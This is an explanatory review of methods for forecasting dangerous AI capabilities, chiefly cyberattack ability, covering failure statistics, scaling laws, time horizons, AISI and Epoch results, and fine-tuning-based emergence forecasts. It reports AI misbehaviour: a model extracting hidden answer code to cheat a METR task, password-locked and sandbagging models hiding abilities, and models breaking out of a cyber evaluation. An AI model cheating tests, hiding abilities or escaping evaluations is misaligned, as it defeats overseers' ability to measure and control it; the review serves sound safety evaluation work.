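Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled the model's actual answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether at least one request would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. The researchers also applied the method to disposition, using multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, but a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in practice.

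This forecast covers more use of the same model. Its equation closely resembles that of Hu and colleagues, but its line runs over the number of requests rather than model size. Training a stronger model could change both the line's slope and its starting point, and Jones and colleagues did not test whether one model's line predicts another's. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when they fail, which a forecast made from the old requests would not account for.

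### How many failures show that an ability is absent?

No number of failures can prove that a model's success rate is exactly zero. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) replaces that claim with one evaluators can test, that the success rate is below a chosen threshold.

The formula that gave the upper bound on a test's miss rate also applies to a model's success rate. Ruling out a success rate of *p* or higher at 95% confidence takes roughly 3/*p* attempts, all of which must fail.

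| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all failures | Cost at $204 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $6,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $61,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $611,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $6.1 million |

A single success raises the number of trials needed to rule out a 1% success rate from 299 to 473. Testing for many abilities also raises the number, because each test adds another chance of wrongly ruling out a dangerous ability. To keep the overall chance of any such error at 5% across ten abilities, a simple correction requires 528 trials with no successes for each ability.

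A small test can also fail to clear a model that is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance that 299 attempts will all fail. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a procedure that checks the evidence after each attempt and stops once it is strong enough either way. When the ability is absent, the procedure needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average. They also reanalysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small to support the policy claims attached to them.

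The right threshold depends on how many times an attacker can try. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so ruling out rates above 1% is reassuring only if attackers get far fewer than 100 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that they measure the success rate that matters. In ExploitBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 41 vulnerabilities three times without a full success. If the 123 runs were independent, the calculation would put its average success rate across the 41 below 2.4%. But an attacker may need to exploit only one vulnerability, and for any one of them, three failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%.

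### Failures at every milestone

Testing each milestone separately can give a tighter upper limit on an agent's success rate from a small number of failures. If an agent fails forty attempts at the whole task, the upper limit on its success rate is 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. If it instead fails ten attempts at each of four milestones, the corresponding limit for one uninterrupted run through all four is about 1 in 16,600, because the agent would have to succeed at every milestone.

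*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much protection this implies depends on what happens after a failure. It calculates how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the test results cover 169 attempts by a simple bound and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same results cover only ten. Many real attacks are closer to the second case, since an intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails.

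Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a test in which two early Gemini models had produced such a record. The result holds only if there is no way to bypass the milestones and the agent does no better in a real attack than from the prepared starting points. They tested neither assumption, and Højmark and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt the first.

Multiplying success rates across milestones also requires that the failures not share a cause. Suppose an agent thinks of the right approach in 1% of attacks, completing every step when it does and none when it doesn't. It will complete 1% of attacks, but multiplying its separate success rates for four milestones would give an estimate of one in 100 million.

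### Better elicitation and the next model

A model that fails three thousand times under test conditions could still succeed often under better ones, which is why Barnett and Thiergart describe test results as a lower bound on ability. In ExploitBench, adding reminders increased the number of vulnerabilities on which GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 from 13 to 22, but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8. AISI's *More compute, more capability* similarly found that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and the apparent pace of progress.

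Lee and Brumley had attributed the weaker models' failures to poor reasoning rather than the 300-turn limit, because many runs stalled with turns to spare. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested two other models and found that stopping early was poor evidence of inability. On the 21 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, one of these models demonstrated 32.4% of the capabilities at first and 67.0% with longer runs and better supporting software. The gains became smaller as runs went on.

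The models' assessments of what they could do were also unreliable. In 11% to 14% of cases where a model called a capability impossible, it later achieved it in the same run. If a wrong assessment makes the model stop early in most runs, repeating the test hundreds of times would not correct for it. AISI advises placing less confidence in claims that a model lacks a capability as the model's scores approach a danger threshold.

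Even with perfect elicitation, a score of zero is little help in predicting how a stronger model will perform. In the invented example above, the model of size 2 succeeds 0.1% of the time, so it has a 74% chance of failing 299 attempts in a row. Those failures would correctly show that its success rate is below 1%, but a model four times larger succeeds 8% of the time. More failures would tighten the limit on the smaller model's rate without showing how fast the rate rises with size. To forecast that rise, a developer would learn more from a few successes at each of several sizes, because a curve can be fitted to them.

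## Extrapolating scores from weaker to stronger models

When models of several sizes each have a few successes, a forecaster can fit a curve to their scores and extend it to a model that does not exist yet. The curve can plot scores against compute, general ability or date, and each choice involves different assumptions. Cybersecurity is the best field for checking these forecasts, because several organisations have published trends there and then tested stronger models.

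### From compute to loss

Pretraining loss is the easiest quantity to forecast. Developers measure it on small models and extend the curve to large ones. A common form is

loss = *h* + *c*/*C*^*γ*,

where *C* is training compute, *h* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and *c* and *γ* are constants. As an invented example, suppose *h* is 1.7, *γ* is 0.15 and the current model's loss is 2.50. Each tenfold increase in compute then shrinks the gap above 1.7 by about 29%, so the loss falls to 2.27 and then to 2.10.

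A developer cannot tell from a loss of 2.10 whether the model can break into a network. In this example, the loss would reach 2.2, the threshold Du and colleagues found for exam questions, at about 23 times the current compute. The developer could calculate that point precisely, but could learn that it mattered only from another model's results.

### From loss to score

On a multiple-choice test, it takes several calculations to get from a model's loss to its score. The model assigns a probability to everything it could write next, including the listed options. The tester keeps only the options' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, which is marked right or wrong.

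Suppose a weaker model assigns 2% probability to the right answer and 1% to the only wrong option, while a stronger model assigns them 4% and 6%. The right answer has become twice as likely, as a falling loss would suggest, but the stronger model gets the question wrong.

In *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much each step in calculating a benchmark score weakens its correlation with compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probability to count only the listed options reduced that share to about 40%. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

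The Brier score did not restore the link, although it had smoothed out some of the jumps in Schaeffer's earlier work. A finer score can therefore make a curve look smoother without making it easier to predict. To predict accuracy, evaluators must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible. This problem may not apply to open-ended hacking tasks, which have no fixed list of wrong answers.

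A broader review, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), found similarly mixed results. Task scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases examined, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Some of the other 61% might follow a different curve, but a forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing the stronger model's scores.

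Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that, with fixed pretraining data, loss tracks ability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer. A developer who changes the data for the next generation can't assume this relationship will hold.

Post-training also complicates extrapolation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift task scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. On the running-total task from an earlier section, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3 did far better than the original, and a forecast based only on pretraining loss could not have distinguished the two.

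Some methods extrapolate a long way. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests predictions across a roughly 18-fold increase in compute and describes other work that starts from about 1% of the target compute. It also describes a two-parameter law that fits accuracy directly, but only for tasks on which models already score above chance, which excludes a dangerous task on which every model scores zero.

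### Observational scaling laws

A developer who trains one family of models at four or five sizes has few data points for fitting a trend. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected the scores of 77 existing public models from 21 families on eight ordinary benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

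They then used principal component analysis, which replaces many related scores with a few weighted averages. Three averages preserved about 97% of the variation in the models' scores. The first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. The second emphasized reasoning, and the third emphasized programming.

Within each family, these measures rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

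*S* = *θ* log *C* + *ν*.

Here *S* is a model's ability, and *θ* and *ν* describe how efficiently its family turns compute into ability. A second equation, shared by all families, connects ability to the score *y* on a harder task:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *a* + *bS*.

The second equation gives an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at low scores and close to 100%, and steep in between. With all three measures of ability, *bS* becomes a weighted sum.

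Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. Curves fitted to models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also predicted several abilities that other researchers had called emergent. Ruan and colleagues registered their curves in advance to check them against future models.

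OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute, so the researchers estimated the model's general ability from its scores on ordinary benchmarks and used that estimate to predict its score on a harder test. This method only works for a model that already exists. To make the same prediction before training, a developer would also need the first equation and would have to assume that the next model turns compute into ability as efficiently as its predecessors.

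The curve is also very sensitive to small errors in low scores. Suppose two models, one unit of ability apart, succeed on 1% and 5% of attempts. The equation predicts 22% for a model one unit stronger than the second, and 59% for a model two units stronger. But if the 1% came from a single success in 100 attempts, the true rate could easily be 0.2% or 3%, which would change the 22% forecast to 58% or 8%. If the weaker model had never succeeded, there would be no value to put in the equation.

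### Capability indices

Few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend over several years, because models reach the top score. A capability index addresses this by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on one numerical scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The usual curve for this is

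expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*))),

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* sets how steeply scores rise. If *s* is 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, 88% on one two units easier and 12% on one two units harder. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores. A forecaster then plots each leading model's ability against its release date and extends the line.

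An index is less useful for showing whether progress has sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes an automatic method for detecting accelerations, but it produced many false alarms on artificial data. One or two models above the trend line are therefore weak evidence of a new trend. An index also measures average ability, so it can rise smoothly while one dangerous ability jumps.

### Time horizons

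A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Evaluators need a set of tasks, a human time for each and the model's success rate on each. Typically, they fit an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time and read off where it crosses 50% or 80%. Repeating this for successive models gives a trend over time, usually an exponential:

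*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *t* is the time since then and *d* is the doubling time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this to short, self-contained hacking tasks. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable. With that limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

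The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 16 minutes, it takes 39 months to reach eight hours when doubling every eight months, but only 23 months when doubling every 4.7 months.

Cheating can make a model's time horizon unclear. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures time horizons on software tasks, found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Counting such runs as successes or failures can affect the trend, but evaluators learn little from either choice about how long a task the model can do honestly.

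### Which forecasts are possible before training?

The methods need different information about the stronger model, which determines when a developer can use them.

| Method | Inputs | Fitted curve | Output | Needed from the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law through loss | Loss and task scores of smaller models | Compute to loss, then loss to score | Task score | Planned compute and a similar training method |
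| Observational scaling law | Many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks and on the harder task | S-shaped curve from general ability to score | Score on the harder task | Its ordinary scores, or its compute and its family's trend |
| Capability index | Scores on many overlapping benchmarks | S-shaped curve for each benchmark, then a line over time | General ability at a given date | Expected release date |
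| Time horizon | Success rates and human task times | Success against task length, then an exponential over time | Length of task at a given date | Expected release date |

Forecasts by date don't require knowing a model's compute, which is often secret. They rely on investment, algorithms and training methods together producing the same rate of progress as before, so a company that scales up unusually quickly can break the trend even if ability rises steadily with compute.

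Historical data are also sparse. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones and became an audit of the available data. It found that few records linked capability with compute, that benchmarks sometimes changed scale between versions, and that many observations came from a few sources. A trend with many data points may therefore contain much less independent evidence than it appears to.

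### A back-test half a year ahead

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested forecasts of model ability in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It grouped past models by half-year and used each group to predict the ability of the next group.

For each forecast, the researchers identified the questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly. They gave the forecasting methods only a model's correct solutions to these easy questions and tested how well the methods predicted its ability on the remaining, harder ones. Since all the answers were correct, the forecasts had to be based on how the model solved the easy questions.

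The most accurate method, pairwise judging, had an AI model compare a new model's transcripts with those of earlier models. Its average squared error was 0.26, versus 1.37 for a baseline that assumed every new model would be only as good as the average model of the previous half-year. That baseline is easy to beat while models are improving, and the researchers did not report how the method compared with a trend over time.

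Pairwise judging had the clearest advantage where models work as agents. Its error was 0.14 in coding, against 2.14 for the baseline, and 0.26 in cybersecurity, against 1.39. In science and mathematics, the improvement was not statistically significant, and in repeat tests over earlier periods the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases.

The forecasts were least accurate in early 2025, for the first reasoning models in the test. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three models without extended reasoning but 6.20 for five reasoning models. The forecasts for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. In the simplest version of the scoring model, an error of 2.5 units means that a model expected to solve half of a set of equally hard questions would solve 92% of them.

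The longer transcripts explained at most part of the error. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the judge, the error fell only from 6.20 to 3.37, and the difference was not statistically significant. The new training method seems to have changed how a model's work on easy problems relates to its ability on hard ones.

The study also found that error grew as new models moved further beyond the strongest earlier one, for every method except pairwise judging. Pairwise judging showed no clear increase in any of the four subjects, though a test with so few models could have missed a small one. The mathematics failure suggests that a new kind of model may be a greater problem than a much stronger model of the old kind, so pairwise judging may still be unsafe to use across a large gap if the new model is of a different kind.

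All of these methods need transcripts from the new model, so they could help a developer decide how thoroughly to test a newly trained model or an early checkpoint, but not whether to start training.

### Two models above AISI's trends

Cybersecurity is a harder test because the forecasters did not know the outcomes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for its hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

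AISI had checked how much the February estimate depended on individual models. With any one of them removed, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Across that range, the projected date for reaching an eight-hour horizon from a 16-minute one varies by less than five months. No single past model determined the trend, but the check could not show that the next models would follow it.

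AISI describes its curve as a fit to past results, not a prediction, and says it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The estimates for long tasks relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task either model could handle.

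Scores on the cyber ranges, which don't contribute to the time horizons, also rose rapidly. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so the failure gave little information about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

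A later checkpoint of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain some of these differences. Even so, no model had completed Cooling Tower before, and the first to do so was a new version of an existing model rather than a new generation.

### Seven months ahead of an index

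*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for the same break in a capability index. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into the index and drew a straight line through the leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

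A forecaster using that line would have expected a model like Mythos Preview in about November 2026, not April. The size of the jump is uncertain, but even the lower end of the interval is well above the trend. The index includes ExploitBench, which came out after Mythos Preview, so nobody could have drawn exactly this line beforehand.

### What can make a trend appear to break

A model can score above a trend because progress has sped up or because evaluators measured the model differently. The results for Mythos Preview make it possible to tell some of these explanations apart.

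Differences between checkpoints explain part of the disagreement about how large the jump was. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, but that the version Anthropic gave to outside partners in April was much stronger. People who compared GPT-5.5 with the early version had good reason to think there was little difference. A forecast should specify which version it concerns, since a test halfway through development may miss a large gain that comes later.

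A larger token budget can't explain why the two models exceeded AISI's time-horizon trend, because every model had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview and the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, also had equal limits on The Last Ones. But AISI found that recent models benefit more from extra tokens, so the measured pace would probably be faster with a larger limit.

Saturated tests tend to hide jumps in capability. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview came close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym, which made it and GPT-5.5 look more similar than they were. The difference was clearer on newer tests such as ExploitGym. AISI had the same problem with its longest tasks, where success rates without the token limit were too high for it to calculate time horizons.

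Spending matters most for results outside controlled tests. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies to secure their software, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in computing credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched.

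Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview made a large advance in exploiting known flaws, but that its advance in finding flaws is less certain. This is reasonable, because benchmarks still showed the advance in exploitation when budgets were fixed, whereas the evidence for discovery reflects both a new model and a sudden increase in searching. At least part of the break in the trend is therefore due to a real change in ability, but two models are too few to establish how fast the new trend is.

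### Zero Energy

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that security experts had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. According to Thesis9, the range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI meant it to stay difficult for some time.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs (an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth) and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

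Besides switching off the models' safeguards and leaving the network without human defenders, AISI made several other choices that limit the result. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that worked poorly in the simulation.
- The systems had security updates only from before September 2026.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
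- The model had only to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.
- A router error let the model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

These caveats mean the test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company. They do much less to explain the difference between the models, because all three were tested on the same range with their safeguards off. The router error could have contributed to the difference if the Astra models alone were able to use it, but that would itself be a difference in ability.

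Sol's score of zero is also uncertain because, as AISI acknowledges, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and 73 million tokens, so a slower model could run out of time or tokens on a task it is able to complete. A longer test might have shown that Sol had a low but nonzero success rate, which a forecaster could have extrapolated.

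Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. If the errors were random, AISI would sometimes have had to lower them, so the run of increases suggests that the forecasts were biased towards slow progress, perhaps because they gave too much weight to models trained by older methods.

### Gradual averages and a sudden success

Irregular tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of hacking tasks. Its results and AISI's show how much the measured improvement depends on the test.

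| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: 226 attacks on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy: one complete attack | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

Irregular calls the increase sharp, and going from 34 to 86 solved FrontierCyber challenges is a large improvement for one generation. Still, Sol scored well above zero on all of Irregular's tests, so a forecaster could see that the underlying abilities existed.

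The difference between Irregular's results and AISI's is too large to be sampling error. Eleven successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%, at 95% confidence. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) were about four times Sol's. If the same ratio had held on Zero Energy, Sol would have succeeded in at least 45% of attempts, and even five consecutive failures would have been unlikely.

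Part of the explanation may be that Zero Energy gives credit only for a complete attack, which makes the curve steeper, as in the example of a 32-step attack. Averaging also matters. Even if each of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges went straight from impossible to reliably solved, the average would rise gradually, because the changes would happen at different levels of ability. Zero Energy is a single network, so its curve isn't smoothed in this way. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly cite evidence that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than individual tasks do.

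A forecaster in June 2026 could have predicted later CyScenarioBench scores fairly well. Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview, released in April, and 36.7% for Mythos 5, released in June. An S-shaped curve through those two points predicts 48% for a leading model in early September. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 59%. The forecast is too low, and two points from one company are very little evidence, but it correctly predicts a substantial improvement.

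The same curve could not have predicted when a model would break into Zero Energy, because nobody knew what CyScenarioBench score that required. Sol scored 27% and never succeeded on the range, while Astra scored 59% and succeeded in every completed run. If the relationship holds for other models, the transition lies between those two scores. AISI could narrow the gap by running models of intermediate strength on Zero Energy, and could start collecting the same data for the next range before any model succeeds on it.

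## Detecting an ability before ordinary tests show it

A developer can fit a curve to scores only if weaker models succeed at least occasionally. If every model does no better than guessing, the developer can still try to bring out the ability with extra training, or look inside the model for components that the ability will need.

### Forecasting from fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of one task, can lift a weak model above guessing on a task that only stronger models can do from a prompt. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that this effect follows a regular pattern, in which a model trained on more examples can be weaker and still start to succeed. A forecaster can measure this pattern in weak models and extrapolate it to estimate how strong a future model must be to succeed without fine-tuning.

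Snell and colleagues used copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, saved at intervals during its training. These copies, called checkpoints, can stand in for models of different sizes because models with the same pretraining loss get similar scores. Du and colleagues had found this for ordinary prompting, and it remained true after fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints on different amounts of data, from the full set of examples down to a few hundred, and tested every resulting model.

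They then fitted a bent line to the scores:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

Here *L* is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which scores start to rise, and *A* is how steeply they rise. The score stays at *B* while *L* is above *E*, then rises linearly as *L* falls below *E*.

The position of the bend depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

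*E*(*D*) = *k* · log(*D*)^*α* + *C*.

*C* is the part of the threshold that doesn't depend on *D*, *k* sets the size of the shift, and *α* sets how the shift changes as examples accumulate. Snell and colleagues call this relationship an emergence law. They estimated the constants by fitting both equations to the data together, and gave the smallest amounts of data the most weight because those are closest to the case they wanted to predict. An extra term accounted for trivial things a model learns from fine-tuning, such as which answer is most common.

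The last step is to set *D* to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt (the few-shot setting). The invented example below uses *k* = 0.06, *α* = 1, *C* = 1.70 and the natural logarithm.

| Examples, *D* | Loss at which scores start to rise, *E*(*D*) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| 5, in the prompt only | 1.80 |

If the available checkpoints have losses between 2.40 and 1.95, the forecaster can observe the first three thresholds. No checkpoint has a low enough loss to show the fourth, but the equation predicts that it is at 1.80. The developer can then use a scaling law to work out how much compute is needed to reach that loss.

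### How far ahead the forecasts reached

Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks: MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and CommonsenseQA. They fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which did learn the tasks. All four forecasts met the criterion for success, which was to come within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true threshold.

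To see how early the method would have worked, they removed the strongest checkpoints and repeated the fit.

| Benchmark | Compute at emergence, relative to the strongest model in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure counts the earliest success, although a forecast made from somewhat stronger checkpoints narrowly failed.

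They also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the three Llama 2 models succeeded 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of the time. Fine-tuning shifted the threshold here too, and the law predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta's largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters.

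That forecast also shows that a margin of 0.1 nats can be generous. The predicted threshold was about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, yet reaching it would take more than four times as many parameters. An error of 0.1 nats in this range would change the predicted size by a factor of two or three, about as large as the lead on CoLA. Most errors on the four benchmarks were well below that margin.

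A method that fails 53% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all four attempts. The researchers also compared several versions of the equation on these same benchmarks, so the results favour the version they recommend. They chose tasks that stronger models were known to have learned, so the study didn't test for false alarms, and the law might still predict a date for a task that models never learn.

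Snell and colleagues acknowledge that some high-stakes decisions need predictions much further in advance. They note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's scores from models with a thousandth of its compute, though only on tasks where the smaller models already succeeded. A developer planning a tenfold increase in compute would be well outside the range in which anyone has checked an emergence law.

The method does help when the training data changes, which causes trouble for other forecasts based on loss. The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text. Snell and colleagues compared them by measuring their loss on the same separate collection of web pages, and correctly predicted that the second version would start to succeed at MMLU earlier. However, they had to fit a new law for each version, so a developer would need early checkpoints trained on the new data.

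### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up the learning of a new one. To study the first possibility, researchers need models that they know have a hidden ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained password-locked models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

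For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

Poor demonstrations were less effective, no matter how many the models trained on. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes, outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which looked for biological and hacking abilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

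Reinforcement learning can replace demonstrations if evaluators can tell good answers from bad ones. The model generates answers and trains on those that score well. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticize code, but it did poorly on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. Evaluators looking for a new dangerous ability could lack an expert to demonstrate it and also have a model that almost never succeeds by chance.

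Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter model and a team trying to make the hidden abilities hard to find. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task still restored full performance in every underperforming model. Demonstrations of other tasks did not, nor did training the models not to refuse. The successful method also sometimes improved models with no hidden abilities, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that the ability was there before. The distinction may not matter to a developer worried about theft, because a thief can fine-tune the model too.

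Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons, because the lock depends on one simple condition and the researchers had usually just trained the model to do the task well. In a small-scale experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that learned the lock from the beginning of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

More importantly for forecasting, all these models already had the ability. The experiments are good evidence that evaluators should fine-tune a model before concluding that it can't do a task. If the model still fails after fine-tuning, the next one may succeed, and one round of fine-tuning doesn't show how much stronger that model would have to be. Fitting an emergence law requires results from many checkpoints and several amounts of fine-tuning data.

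### Agents

There is less evidence about agents. Snell and colleagues tested tasks that a model completes in one answer, and warn that fine-tuning may work less well when an agent has to combine many skills.

*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) gave models with 1, 4 and 30 billion parameters extra training in agent work, and they scored 20.4%, 32.7% and 48.9% on research tasks. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have predicted about 51% for the third, which is close to the actual score. This is ordinary extrapolation rather than prediction of a jump, because even the smallest model scored far above zero.

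Fine-tuning an agent may take only a few demonstrations. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model trained on 78 carefully chosen examples of coding and research work scored 73.5% on an agent benchmark, beating models trained on up to 128 times as many. A weaker model might not learn as much from so few. These results also don't show that evaluators can use fine-tuned weak agents to predict when a stronger agent will succeed without fine-tuning.

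For long cyberattacks, the floor effect could return even after fine-tuning. Evaluators can fit an emergence law only if some fine-tuned checkpoints succeed, and a weak model might fail to complete a 32-step attack however many examples it is fine-tuned on. Evaluators could fit the law to partial progress instead, but this would predict when models can reach a certain stage of the attack, and the ability to complete it might emerge much later.

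### The danger of training on dangerous tasks

If fine-tuning works, it creates a model more dangerous than the original. Fitting an emergence law to ten checkpoints and six amounts of data would require sixty such models. The training examples are also a hazard, since a collection of working attacks would be valuable to a thief even without the model. The developer therefore has to choose the security level for the whole exercise before knowing how capable the fine-tuned models will be.

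Fine-tuning can also change a model's disposition. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch) studies how training on narrowly harmful data can make a model misbehave much more widely. Training an agent to hack might therefore also make it less likely to stay within the test. OpenAI's models have already broken out of one cyber evaluation without such training.

Evaluators could avoid much of this risk by fine-tuning models on a harmless substitute, such as planning work with a microbe that isn't dangerous. They would then need evidence that the two abilities appear at about the same loss. The abilities may appear at different losses if the developer has removed dangerous material from the training data.

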